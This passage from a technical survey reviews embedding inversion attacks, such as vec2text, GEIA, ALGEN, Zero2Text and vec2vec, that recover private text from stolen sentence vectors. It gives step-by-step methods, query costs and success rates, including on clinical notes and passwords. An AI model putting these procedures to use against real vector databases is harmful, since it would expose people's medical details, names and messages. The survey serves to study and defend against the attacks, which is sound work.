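| BERT | Independent words | 89.7% | 36.8% | 52.2% |
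| BERT | One word at a time | 60.2% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| ALBERT | Independent words | 95.9% | 48.7% | 64.6% |
| ALBERT | One word at a time | 76.8% | 72.1% | 74.3% |

The first version returned few words, but most were correct. For a BERT embedding of a sentence with ten different words, these rates would give about four correct words and an occasional wrong one. The second version would give about six correct words and four wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from near-synonyms. If a vector fits "doctor" and "physician" equally well, the first version may return neither because each gets too low a probability, while the second returns one of them.

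The second version has the better F1 score, but some attackers would prefer the first. Someone looking for evidence of a particular illness could rely on recovered words that are right nine times out of ten, even if the attack misses most of the sentence.

### How much the attacks recovered

The table gives F1 scores for all four encoders. The black-box figures are for the version that predicts one word at a time.

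| Encoder | White-box, direct | White-box, lower layer | Black-box | White-box, lower layer, with Wikipedia | Black-box, with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.7% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 52.6% | 60.8% |
| Small transformer | 35.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| BERT | 0.9% | 49.7% | 59.8% | 45.1% | 55.3% |
| ALBERT | 3.1% | 62.3% | 74.3% | 59.9% | 72.3% |

The black-box attack did better than both white-box attacks on three of the four encoders, so keeping the weights secret would have protected only the small transformer, and only by about 8 points. Depth offered no protection either, since the black-box attack recovered more of the words from the 12-layer ALBERT than from the three-layer transformer.

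The attacker also didn't need text in the same style. Switching from novels to Wikipedia lowered the black-box scores by only 2 to 4.5 points. But the Wikipedia set was four times as large, which may have made up for some of the difference in style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

It is harder to say how much private information these scores represent, because "the" counts as much as the name of a disease, and common words are easy to guess. Song and Raghunathan did not report how well guessing frequent words would do without the vector. It would surely achieve some of the 59.8% on BERT, but not all of it, because no fixed list of words could match most of 100,000 different sentences. The test sentences were also short, so the results may not apply to the longer passages that many databases store.

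On the other hand, the attacker knew nothing about the form of the text. Song and Raghunathan point out that Pan and colleagues recovered more, at about the same time, by assuming that the text followed a known pattern. An attacker on a hospital's appointment system could often assume this too.

### Authors and training texts

Song and Raghunathan also tested whether a vector reveals who wrote a sentence. The attacker had 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 authors and trained a linear classifier on their embeddings. For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the same sentences as plain text. They counted a guess as correct if the right author was among the top five. With the two encoders they had trained on neighbouring sentences, the attack was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of identifying authors from text.

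The encoders' training probably explains this. It gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors, and neighbouring sentences in a book usually have the same author, so the encoders learned something about style although that wasn't the goal of the training. A vector still reveals no more than the sentence itself, because anyone with the sentence and the encoder could compute the vector and run the same attack. But removing the names from a set of comments and storing only their vectors would not hide who wrote them from someone with a few samples of the authors' writing.

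The membership tests targeted the encoder's training data rather than a stolen vector. If an encoder has learned from two neighbouring sentences, their vectors should be unusually similar, so the attacker guesses "member" when the similarity is high. The attack's advantage is the share of members it identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly accepts, which is 0 for random guessing. The advantage was below 0.1 for pairs of sentences but reached 0.3 for whole books with unusual vocabulary. Results were similar for word-embedding tables, which store one vector per word, at below 0.1 for passages around common words and about 0.3 for passages around rare ones. These encoders leaked much less about their training texts than about the texts people later gave them.

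### Official guidance on embedding inversion

Security guidance covers embedding inversion only briefly. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no separate entry for it and puts model inversion under data reconstruction, which it defines as recovering a model's training data. Recovering a message from a vector database therefore falls outside the definition. The taxonomy does count unauthorised access to a RAG system's documents as a privacy compromise, but its examples involve the language model, such as a user asking it to repeat a document that it was only supposed to summarise.

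NIST also lists capabilities that an attacker may have, such as querying a model or controlling its training data. The list does not include holding vectors that a model computed for someone else. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, so its taxonomy does not cover copying a database of vectors. It also has no name for inverting the stolen vectors.

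The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes the attack in its 2025 list for applications built on large language models. The eighth entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, warns that attackers can invert embeddings and recover "significant amounts of source information". It cites Song and Raghunathan and a later attack on whole sentences.

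That entry covers inversion in one sentence, as one of five risks. The others include poisoned documents and leaks between customers who share a database. None of the three example scenarios involves inversion. OWASP recommends strict access controls, checks on incoming data, careful labelling when combining datasets, and detailed logs of what the system retrieves. Access controls make it harder to obtain the vectors, which every inversion attack requires, and logs may help detect a theft. But none of these measures makes a vector harder to invert once someone has it.

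OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August, based partly on thousands of real security incidents. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, down one place from 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2025 category covered much besides inversion, so the drop is weak evidence about how often attackers invert vectors.

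## Recovering whole sentences by querying the encoder

The 2020 attacks recovered words without their order. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) trained a language model to write out the whole sentence from its vector. A few months later, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, in which the attacker embeds each guess with the victim's encoder and uses the result to correct the guess.

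### Writing a sentence from its vector

A language model such as GPT-2 turns each token it has read into a vector and predicts the next token from these vectors. Li and colleagues placed the sentence's embedding in front of them, as if it were the first token. They call this a generative embedding inversion attack, or GEIA. The attacker embeds many sentences by querying the encoder φ, then trains GPT-2 to minimise

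−Σ log Pr(wᵢ | φ(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where w₀, w₁ and so on are the tokens of sentence x. Once trained, the model writes a sentence from a stolen vector without further queries.

The GEIA experiments targeted five open encoders, using about 133,000 training sentences from casual conversations and 209,000 from a Wikipedia-based collection. GEIA recovered about 10% of the chat sentences exactly, ignoring punctuation, but no more than 1% of the Wikipedia sentences, which were longer and mentioned far more people and places. On average it recovered around 40% of the named entities (names of people, places and organisations) in the chats and 15% in the Wikipedia text. One test question asked for the population of Fresno in 2010. Nine of ten reconstructions included the year, but only three named Fresno, and most of the others had "the city" instead.

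Li and colleagues tested how much an attacker could guess without the vector by giving a separate GPT-2 model the earlier messages in a conversation and the first word of the next one. The model recovered about 23% of the words, compared with 60% to 72% for GEIA.

Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. Most of their GEIA results were close to the originals, but the older word-set attacks did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the Wikipedia text, one of these older attacks had a higher F1 score than GEIA on all five encoders, but it recovered at most 3% of the named entities, while GEIA recovered 12% to 17%. F1 gives "the" as much weight as "Fresno", so it understates GEIA's advantage.

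### Guess, embed, compare and correct

GEIA makes one attempt at each sentence, while Vec2text lets the attacker check an attempt against the stolen vector e and try again. Vec2text uses two models, both based on T5, a language model that takes one sequence as input and generates another.

1. Embed a large collection of texts and train the first model to write each text from its vector.
2. Run this model on the training vectors and embed its guesses. Train the second model, the corrector, to write the original text from the guess, the guess's vector, the original's vector and the difference between the two vectors.
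3. To attack e, use the first model to write an initial guess.
4. Embed the current guess x and compute the difference e − φ(x).
5. Have the corrector write a new guess, and return to step 4.

The corrector learns from millions of examples which edits to a text correspond to which differences between vectors. Its training covers only one correction per text, but the attacker can apply it repeatedly.

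In an example from Morris and colleagues, the original sentence describes the artist Nabo Gass. The first guess already included his name, and the table shows the other details.

| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity to e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | an artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | b. 18 August 1954 | Egeland | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
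| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The attacker can see the last column without knowing the original. The second guess had the wrong day and birthplace despite a similarity of 0.99. The last round only added a comma.

Feedback from the encoder accounts for most of the attack's success. In one experiment, the share of texts recovered exactly rose from 1.5% to 52.0% after 50 rounds of correction. A corrector trained without the guesses' vectors reached only 4.2%. The initial guess mattered much less. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 51.6% of texts when it started from the first model's guess and 49.8% when it started from the word "the" repeated 32 times.

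The attacker can also follow several guesses at once, a method called beam search. With a beam of two, the corrector generates two new versions of each of two guesses. The attacker embeds all four and keeps the two closest to e. With a beam of eight, the widest that Morris and colleagues tried, each round produces up to 64 candidates, so 50 rounds can take 3,200 queries for one stolen vector.

### How much vec2text recovered

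Exact match is the percentage of reconstructions that are identical to the original. It gives no credit for near misses, so researchers also report BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts matching runs of words. If pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the reconstruction that also appear in the original, then

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the reconstruction is shorter than the original, in which case it lowers the score.

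Suppose the original is "the nurse called my brother after lunch today" and the reconstruction has "mother" instead of "brother". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven word pairs, three of the six three-word sequences and one of the five four-word sequences. This single wrong word lowers BLEU from 100 to 50, so a score near 97 means very few errors. Like F1, BLEU doesn't measure how sensitive each word is.

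The main test used GTR-base and Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. F1 here counts tokens regardless of order.

| Method | BLEU | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-set attack of Song and Raghunathan | 0.3 | 51 | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 attack of Li and colleagues | 1.0 | 47 | 0.0% |
| Vec2text, first guess only | 31.9 | 67 | 0.0% |
| First guess with beam search | 34.5 | 67 | 1.0% |
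| 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0.0% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% |

Correction and beam search together raised exact recovery from almost nothing to 92%. They don't explain the gap between GEIA and vec2text's first guess, because both of those generate the text in a single attempt. GEIA had scored much higher on short chat sentences, so its low BLEU score of 1.0 here may partly reflect a poor fit between this version and the new data.

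The attacker has to embed five million passages to train the attack model and a first guess for each one to train the corrector, which makes about ten million queries in all. Anyone can run GTR-base on their own computer, and Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million 70-token documents with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 would have cost $35 at 2023 prices. At the same prices, 3,200 queries about a 32-token text would cost about one cent. The price won't deter many attackers, so a provider that wants to stop the attack would have to limit or block queries.

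Morris and colleagues also attacked clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a hospital database. Patients' names had been removed from the notes, so the researchers used a version with invented names added. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2text recovered 89% of full names, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Its first guess recovered just 11% of full names, so most came from the correction process rather than the model's general knowledge of such notes. Vec2text was least accurate on detailed medical descriptions, including terms such as "hypoxic". An attacker could therefore often learn whose note it was but get some of the medical details wrong.

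### An independent check

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the released vec2text models. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, slightly more than the original 92.0%. They didn't train new models, so this confirms that the released attack works but doesn't test whether someone else could train an equally good one. They also found that an attacker with limited time generally gains more from extra rounds of correction than from a wider beam.

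Seputis and colleagues could not repeat one of the main results for OpenAI's encoder. Morris and colleagues had recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages with a model trained for that length, but they never released that model. Seputis and colleagues used the one that was released, which was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and recovered only 4.8%. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the same model did very well on even shorter questions from Quora. The difference may be that the questions are complete, whereas passages cut to 32 tokens often stop mid-sentence.

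The 128-token model could recover some passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. Seputis and colleagues embedded 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths from a 2015 leak. The attack recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base attack recovered none. They embedded each password on its own, so these rates may not apply to a password inside a longer message.

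### Longer and less familiar texts

Exact recovery becomes much harder as texts get longer. With OpenAI's encoder, exact matches fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages averaging 81 tokens. Longer texts offer more chances for a mistake, but if the error rate per token had stayed the same, about 28% of the longer passages would still have been exact (0.609 raised to the power 81/32). The attack therefore made more errors per token on the longer passages. It still recovered most of their words, with an F1 score of 84.

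The next table shows BLEU scores on several public collections, again for OpenAI's encoder. The attack model was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages.

| Collection | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
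| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| SciFact | 127.4 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The effect of length is clear in both columns, but the effect of unfamiliar text is harder to measure. MS MARCO and Climate-Fever have texts of similar length, but only MS MARCO was familiar to the attack model. The gap between them was 15 points in the original results but only 3 in the reproduction. The original tests used as few as 90 texts per collection and possibly several versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference between the two gaps.

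These results don't show that long documents are safe, because splitting them into shorter passages for search would make this attack easier. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens.

### Other languages

In *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024) extended these attacks to multilingual encoders, assuming black-box access. They suggest that multilingual models may be more vulnerable than English-only ones, partly because defences designed for English may fail on other languages. Such a failure would not by itself mean that a vector reveals more about a French sentence than an English one.

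In *Against All Odds*, Chen and others tested the attack on 20 languages from eight families. Languages written in Arabic and Cyrillic scripts were particularly vulnerable, as were Indo-Aryan languages. According to *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024), the attack had the same two parts as vec2text, a first model and a corrector, and used a multilingual version of T5.

Attack models often produce text in the wrong language, which makes the usual word-overlap scores misleading. In an example from *ALGEN* (2025), the original text was the French phrase "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone" (an organic compound containing only carbon), and the attack returned "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The attack scores close to zero because the two phrases share almost no words, although it recovered most of the meaning. Translating the output into French before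 scoring gives a fairer result.

### Three encoders under the same attack

Many systems now use newer encoders than the ones Morris and colleagues attacked. Elaasar and Lopes trained new vec2text models for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. Training each model took between 32 and 62 hours on five graphics cards. They tested the models on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

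| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These rates are far below 92%, but probably not mainly because the encoders are newer. The attack recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, the encoder in the 92% result, even though the passages were shorter. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and no beam search, while the original attack used 50 rounds with beam search. Their attack models had also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, while the original attack model for GTR-base had trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages.

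The Quora questions are a closer comparison because they were also short and the attack model was also trained on MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens. With 50 rounds and beam search, Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of the questions exactly from an older OpenAI encoder. A longer search would probably raise the rates in the table too, and Elaasar and Lopes don't treat their results as an upper limit.

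They also warn against using the results to rank encoders by privacy. They trained each attack once, so another run might give a different order. The attacks may also not have been trained equally well. The reported step counts for the first-guess models are about 137,000 updates for text-embedding-3-small and 34,000 for GTR-base, although running times and speeds suggest that both saw the same amount of text. With only five corrections, a better first guess could affect the results. Output size doesn't settle the ranking, because the three encoders differ in many other ways.

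The health category scored highest for all three encoders, but no test separated the effect of medical vocabulary from that of stock phrases. The researchers also didn't count how many names, numbers or other sensitive details the attack recovered. That count matters because even an inexact reconstruction might reveal someone's illness, and a sentence recovered exactly might contain nothing private.

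### Diffusion models and the cost of losing feedback

Vec2text has to query the encoder throughout an attack, so the provider may notice or block it. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) trained an attack model that needs no queries once it has a stolen vector. It starts with a row of blanks and predicts the tokens at all positions together, using the vector to adjust the calculations in every layer. In one version, it then blanks out the 5% of tokens it is least confident about and predicts them again. The process takes eight passes through the model.

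The attacker still needs vectors from the encoder to train the model. Xiao used two million texts of 32 tokens and trained a separate model for each of three open encoders. An attacker could query the encoder for these vectors well before stealing a database, or could use leaked pairs of texts and vectors if they had enough.

Xiao's post announcing the work gives 81.3% token accuracy as a key result. The current version of the paper states that this figure comes from the training data and should not be read as performance on new texts. A language model without the vector got only 2.1% of tokens right, so the attack does extract information from the vector. However, its best exact-match rate was 13.1%, far lower than vec2text's in its main test.

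Xiao attributes the gap to the lack of feedback. The model never embeds its output to compare it with the stolen vector, so it can't detect when a fluent sentence is wrong. The experiment by Morris and colleagues supports this, since exact matches fell from 52.0% to 4.2% when their corrector ran without this feedback.

The four attacks need different amounts of access to the encoder. Their recovery rates come from tests on different texts and encoders, so only large differences in these rates are informative.

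| Attack | Texts embedded for training | Queries per stolen vector | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 133,000 to 209,000 | None | About 10% of chat sentences, at most 1% of Wikipedia sentences |
| Morris and colleagues | 5 million, plus a first guess for each | Up to about 3,200 | 92.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages |
| Elaasar and Lopes | About 8.7 million, plus a first guess for each | About 5 | 6.0% to 47.4%, depending on text and encoder |
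| Xiao | 2 million | None | 13.1% at best |

Xiao suggests adding a short correction step that uses an approximate copy of the encoder. The attacker would regain some of the feedback without querying the original, but the corrections would be only as reliable as the copy.

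## Attacks with few or no queries to the encoder

Vec2text is accurate, but it needs millions of queries to the victim's encoder, which not every attacker can make. Newer attacks replace most or all of these queries with, for example, leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, a general-purpose language model or a very large number of stolen vectors. So far they recover much less of the exact wording than Vec2text does.

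Most of these studies report ROUGE-L. The usual version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and computes F1 from its length. Suppose the original is "the nurse called my brother after lunch today" and the attack returns "my brother called the nurse today". All six returned words are in the original, so an F1 score that ignores word order is 86. But the longest sequence in the same order has only three words, such as "the nurse today", so ROUGE-L is 43.

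Even a useless attack scores above 0, because common words match by chance. In *ALGEN*'s tests, random vectors scored about 7 on one dataset and 12 on another.

### Training an imitation of the encoder

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, assumed an attacker who cannot query the encoder at all but has some leaked pairs. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate encoder g so that, for each leaked text x with vector e, g(x) is close to e. Adversarial training also pushes the surrogate's vectors to be indistinguishable from the victim's.
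2. Embed public texts with g, which costs nothing and which the provider cannot see.
3. Train a language model to write each text from its vector g(x).
4. Give this model the stolen vectors.

The attacker needs the pairs only to teach the surrogate how the victim's encoder arranges texts, since the language model can learn to write sentences from public text. *ALGEN* reports that its attack used about 8,000 pairs.

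It did better than training on the pairs directly, but its scores were still low. For one of OpenAI's encoders, Raelijohn and colleagues cite a ROUGE-L of 22 on QNLI, a collection of questions and Wikipedia sentences, compared with 14 for a version of GEIA. On news articles, the scores were 13 and 6. A score of 13 is close to the score for random vectors on one of the other datasets, so it is unclear how much information the news vectors leaked.

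The surrogate also needs enough suitable pairs. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained it on 1,000 pairs of general web text and tested it on search passages and medical papers, where it scored only 5 to 7. This test changed both the number of pairs and the type of text, so it doesn't show which caused the low scores.

### Translating vectors with a single matrix

Chen, Xu and Bjerva developed ALGEN, an attack that trains its decoder without the victim's encoder. The attacker picks their own encoder and trains a decoder on 150,000 public texts to turn that encoder's vectors back into text. Training took three hours on one graphics card. The attacker then needs only a way to translate the victim's vectors into their own encoder's space.

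ALGEN uses a matrix W for this. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with their own encoder, puts the results in the rows of a matrix E_A, and puts the victim's vectors for the same texts in the rows of E_V. They choose W to minimise

Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²,

where vᵢ and aᵢ are the victim's and the attacker's vectors for text i. This is ordinary least squares, with the solution

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A.

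To read a stolen vector e, the attacker computes eW and gives it to the decoder. The same decoder works for any victim, so only W has to change.

The table shows how the results depend on the number of pairs. The range in the fourth row covers six encoders, including two from OpenAI.

| Input to the decoder | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 7 |
| Translated with 1 pair | About 10 |
| Translated with 30 pairs | Over 20 |
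| Translated with 1,000 pairs | 38 to 46 |
| The attacker's own vectors, with no translation needed | 54 |

With 1,000 pairs, vec2text stayed below 20. The last row is effectively ALGEN's upper limit, since the decoder would still make errors even if the translation were perfect. With 1,000 pairs, the translated vectors already had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.95 to the attacker's own vectors for the same texts, so a better decoder would probably help more than a better matrix.

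The abstract of *ALGEN* describes an attack with a single pair as partially successful, but the algebra suggests otherwise. With fewer pairs than dimensions, E_Vᵀ E_V has no inverse, and the usual substitute is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest W that fits. For a single pair (v, a), this gives

eW = ((e · v) / ‖v‖²) · a.

Every translated vector is therefore a multiple of a, the attacker's vector for the one leaked text. For example, if v = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1), the stolen vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) become (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), which point in the same direction. The decoder receives at most one number about each target. Most of the rise from 7 to 10 probably comes from giving the decoder a realistic vector instead of a random one. A second pair, matching (0, 1) to (1, 0), would let the attacker tell the two stolen vectors apart.

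ALGEN is also less accurate on unfamiliar text. With the same decoder and 1,000 pairs, it scored 15 to 22 on MS MARCO passages. For OpenAI's older encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, its score on BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, fell from 29 to 5. The attack still found some of the words but few of the phrases. Even on familiar text, its F1 score for named entities was only 20 to 24. For ada-002, it was 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

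A thousand pairs is a low requirement, whether the attacker gets them by querying the encoder or finds them in a stolen database.

### Letting a language model propose the text

An attacker who can query the encoder can also do without an inversion model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSInvert, which uses an ordinary language model to search for the text. The model writes piece by piece, and at each step the attacker embeds the candidate continuations and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. The first pass starts from an open-ended prompt and produces a rough draft. In later passes the model paraphrases and corrects the draft, still guided by the stolen vector. The attacker needs no pairs and no training for each encoder, but must query the encoder during the search.

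Zero2Text reduces the number of queries by predicting most of the encoder's answers. The attacker has a local encoder, which is free to use, and learns during the attack how to translate its vectors into the victim's space. For each new token:

1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 varied continuations of the text so far.
2. The attacker embeds the continuations locally and translates the results with the current matrix W.
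3. They send the most promising ones to the victim's encoder.
4. They refit W with the new answers, score all the continuations again and keep the ten best texts.

The matrix runs in the opposite direction to ALGEN's, from the attacker's space to the victim's. If the rows of E are the local vectors of all the texts queried so far, and the rows of Ẽ are the victim's vectors for them, then

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ.

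This is ridge regression. The term λI, with λ = 0.1, penalises large entries in W and ensures that the inverse exists even when there are few queries.

Each continuation gets the score

S = Z(language model's score) + c · Z(cosine similarity to the stolen vector),

where Z puts the two quantities on a common scale and c measures how well W has been predicting the encoder's answers. Early in the search W is unreliable, so the language model has more influence. As W improves, c rises and the stolen vector counts for more. The attack can also send fewer queries in each round, and cuts the number by a fifth each time.

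In tests on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 texts to the encoder for each stolen vector, compared with 3,144 for vec2text's correction process. Many of Zero2Text's texts were only a few words long, so they totaled about 14,000 tokens, compared with 83,000 for vec2text.

These queries are for one vector, so an attacker with 1,000 vectors would need about 2.2 million. Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text with about 17 million queries but then used about five per vector, so their approach would take fewer queries in total for more than roughly 8,000 vectors. Zero2Text suits an attacker who wants to read a few particular messages.

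The next table gives the scores for text-embedding-3-small. Kim and colleagues gave the other attacks 1,000 pairs of general web text and tested all of them on 200 texts from each collection.

| Attack | MS MARCO: ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 | Medical papers: ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text with corrections | 8.3 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| ALGEN | 13.7 | 1.9 | 14.2 | 1.9 |
| Zero2Text | 25.6 | 17.1 | 25.6 | 18.0 |

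The vec2text scores are a poor measure of that attack, because it had 1,000 training texts instead of five million. The comparison with ALGEN is fairer, since ALGEN was designed for 1,000 pairs. Zero2Text's advantage seems to come partly from information in the vectors, not only from a language model writing plausible sentences. When the researchers added random perturbations to the vectors of the medical papers, Zero2Text's ROUGE-L fell by about 16 points, from 25.6 to 9.7, and ALGEN's fell by about 5, from 14.2 to 8.9.

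Switching to a different local encoder raised Zero2Text's ROUGE-L on MS MARCO to 29.3, so the reported scores are probably not its limit. But the attack was limited to tokens made of ASCII characters, so as tested it could not recover text in Arabic or Cyrillic script.

### Translating without any pairs

The attacker with the least access has only a database of vectors from the system. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know which encoder produced the vectors and cannot query it, but knows that the vectors represent text in, say, English, and has a different encoder of their own.

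The vec2vec method relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar patterns. If one encoder puts medical texts near fitness texts and far from legal ones, another probably does too, even though the numbers in their vectors are unrelated. With enough vectors from each encoder, the attacker may be able to align the two patterns without knowing what text any of the stolen vectors represents.

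Vec2vec trains a network F₁ to translate the victim's vectors into the attacker's space and a network F₂ to translate back. The two networks share a middle section. Training combines four losses. The formulas below are for a victim's vector x, and the attacker's vectors have matching terms.

- **Adversarial loss.** Discriminators, like those in a GAN, try to tell translated vectors from real ones. The translators learn to fool them, both in the output and in the shared middle section.
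- **Reconstruction loss**, ‖R₁(x) − x‖². R₁ takes a vector into the shared section and back to its own space, which should leave it unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss**, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖². Translating a vector and then translating it back should return the original.
- **Vector space preservation**, (xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))². Two texts should be as similar after translation as before. (The printed formula compares vectors of unrelated texts from the two collections, presumably a misprint.)

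The losses rule out different mistakes. A translator could swap medical and legal texts on the way out and swap them back on the return trip. The cycle loss would not penalise this, and the discriminators might not detect it if the two groups had similar shapes. The last loss would penalise it, because the swap puts legal texts next to fitness texts. But preserving similarities is not enough on its own, because rotating the whole space leaves them all unchanged. The adversarial loss helps to find the right rotation.

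For one pair of encoders, the researchers removed the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss and the discriminators for the shared section one at a time. Each time, the translator performed roughly at chance.

They usually trained vec2vec on a million vectors from each encoder. All the texts came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, but the two encoders' sets had no texts in common. To test each translation, they checked whether the closest of the second encoder's real vectors for 8,192 texts belonged to the right text. It did for 82% to 100% of translations across 20 combinations of five encoders. For the six combinations in which both encoders were built on the same underlying model, untranslated vectors did about as well.

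The number of stolen vectors matters a lot. The attacker can freely produce vectors from their own encoder, and in this experiment they always had a million of them.

| Stolen vectors used for training | Closest vector was the right one | Average rank of the right vector among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 81% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 92% | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.7 |

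The attack therefore threatens large collections more than small ones. A database of 10,000 passages would be too small for this version.

### What the translated vectors reveal

A real attacker has no list of correct vectors to choose from, so Jha and colleagues also tested what one could learn from the translated vectors. First, they guessed a text's topic by embedding the names of 19 topics with the attacker's encoder and finding the closest one. When the two encoders were built on different models, this gave a correct topic for 24% to 37% of tweets, compared with 4% to 22% without translation. The correct vectors gave 24% to 34%, so the translation lost little of what this simple method could detect.

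The results on hospital records were much weaker. For each record, the attacker picked ten of 2,673 disease descriptions and succeeded if at least one was right. Averaged over the 14 combinations of encoders built on different models, the success rate was 20% with translation and 9% without. With the correct vectors, it was 76% to 100%. For the other six combinations, translating the vectors made the results worse.

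The researchers then ran ZSInvert on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails, querying the attacker's own encoder. GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. It answered "yes" for 80% of the emails with the best combination of encoders. This criterion is lenient. For example, one email about an expense report awaiting approval became a sentence about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the subject but almost none of the wording. The researchers also did not run a control with reconstructions of unrelated emails, so it is unclear how often the judge would have answered "yes" by chance.

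Vec2vec has several other weaknesses:

- **Unfamiliar text.** The closest vector was the right one for only 1% to 60% of hospital records when the two encoders were built on different models.
- **Other kinds of encoder.** Translations into the space of CLIP, which handles both images and text, matched the right vector at most 35% of the time.
- **Unstable training.** For two encoders built on different models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy.

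The instability may be a bigger problem for an attacker than for a researcher. The attacker has no correct pairs for measuring accuracy, so they would need another way to recognise a successful run, such as checking whether the inverted texts make sense. A full run usually took one to seven days on a graphics card. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

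The hospital test was also easier than a real theft because the translator had trained on a million vectors that the victim's encoder made from Natural Questions before it translated the hospital records. Someone who stole a hospital's database would have only vectors of hospital records to train on, and might have to match them with vectors of very different public texts. The experiments don't show whether vec2vec would work in that case.

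### Identifying the encoder

If the victim uses an open encoder, identifying it would help the attacker much more than translation would, because the attacker could then download it. An attacker who recognised even one public document in a stolen database might identify the encoder by embedding that document with each likely encoder and looking for a matching vector.

The July 2026 attack by Raelijohn and colleagues identifies the encoder from search results instead of vectors. They tested it on 13 open encoders. When the system returned three passages per search, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions (17%) were each enough to distinguish the right encoder from all the others. With five passages, 61% were, because longer lists are more likely to differ between encoders. All 11 of the random strings they tried also worked. In a test with a complete RAG system, the language model generally refused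 to answer random strings, but the system still showed the retrieved passages.

This attack recovers no text, but the same paper compares six attacks that do, and correctly lists each as needing either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. That requirement doesn't hold for every attack, because vec2vec, which appeared more than a year earlier and is missing from the comparison, needs neither. It may still hold for recovering exact wording, since vec2vec has so far recovered only topics, some attributes and loose paraphrases. The comparison also lists ALGEN as needing leaked vectors but not their texts. ALGEN needs the texts too, because the attacker has to embed them with their own encoder to fit the matrix.

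### Recovering content without the wording

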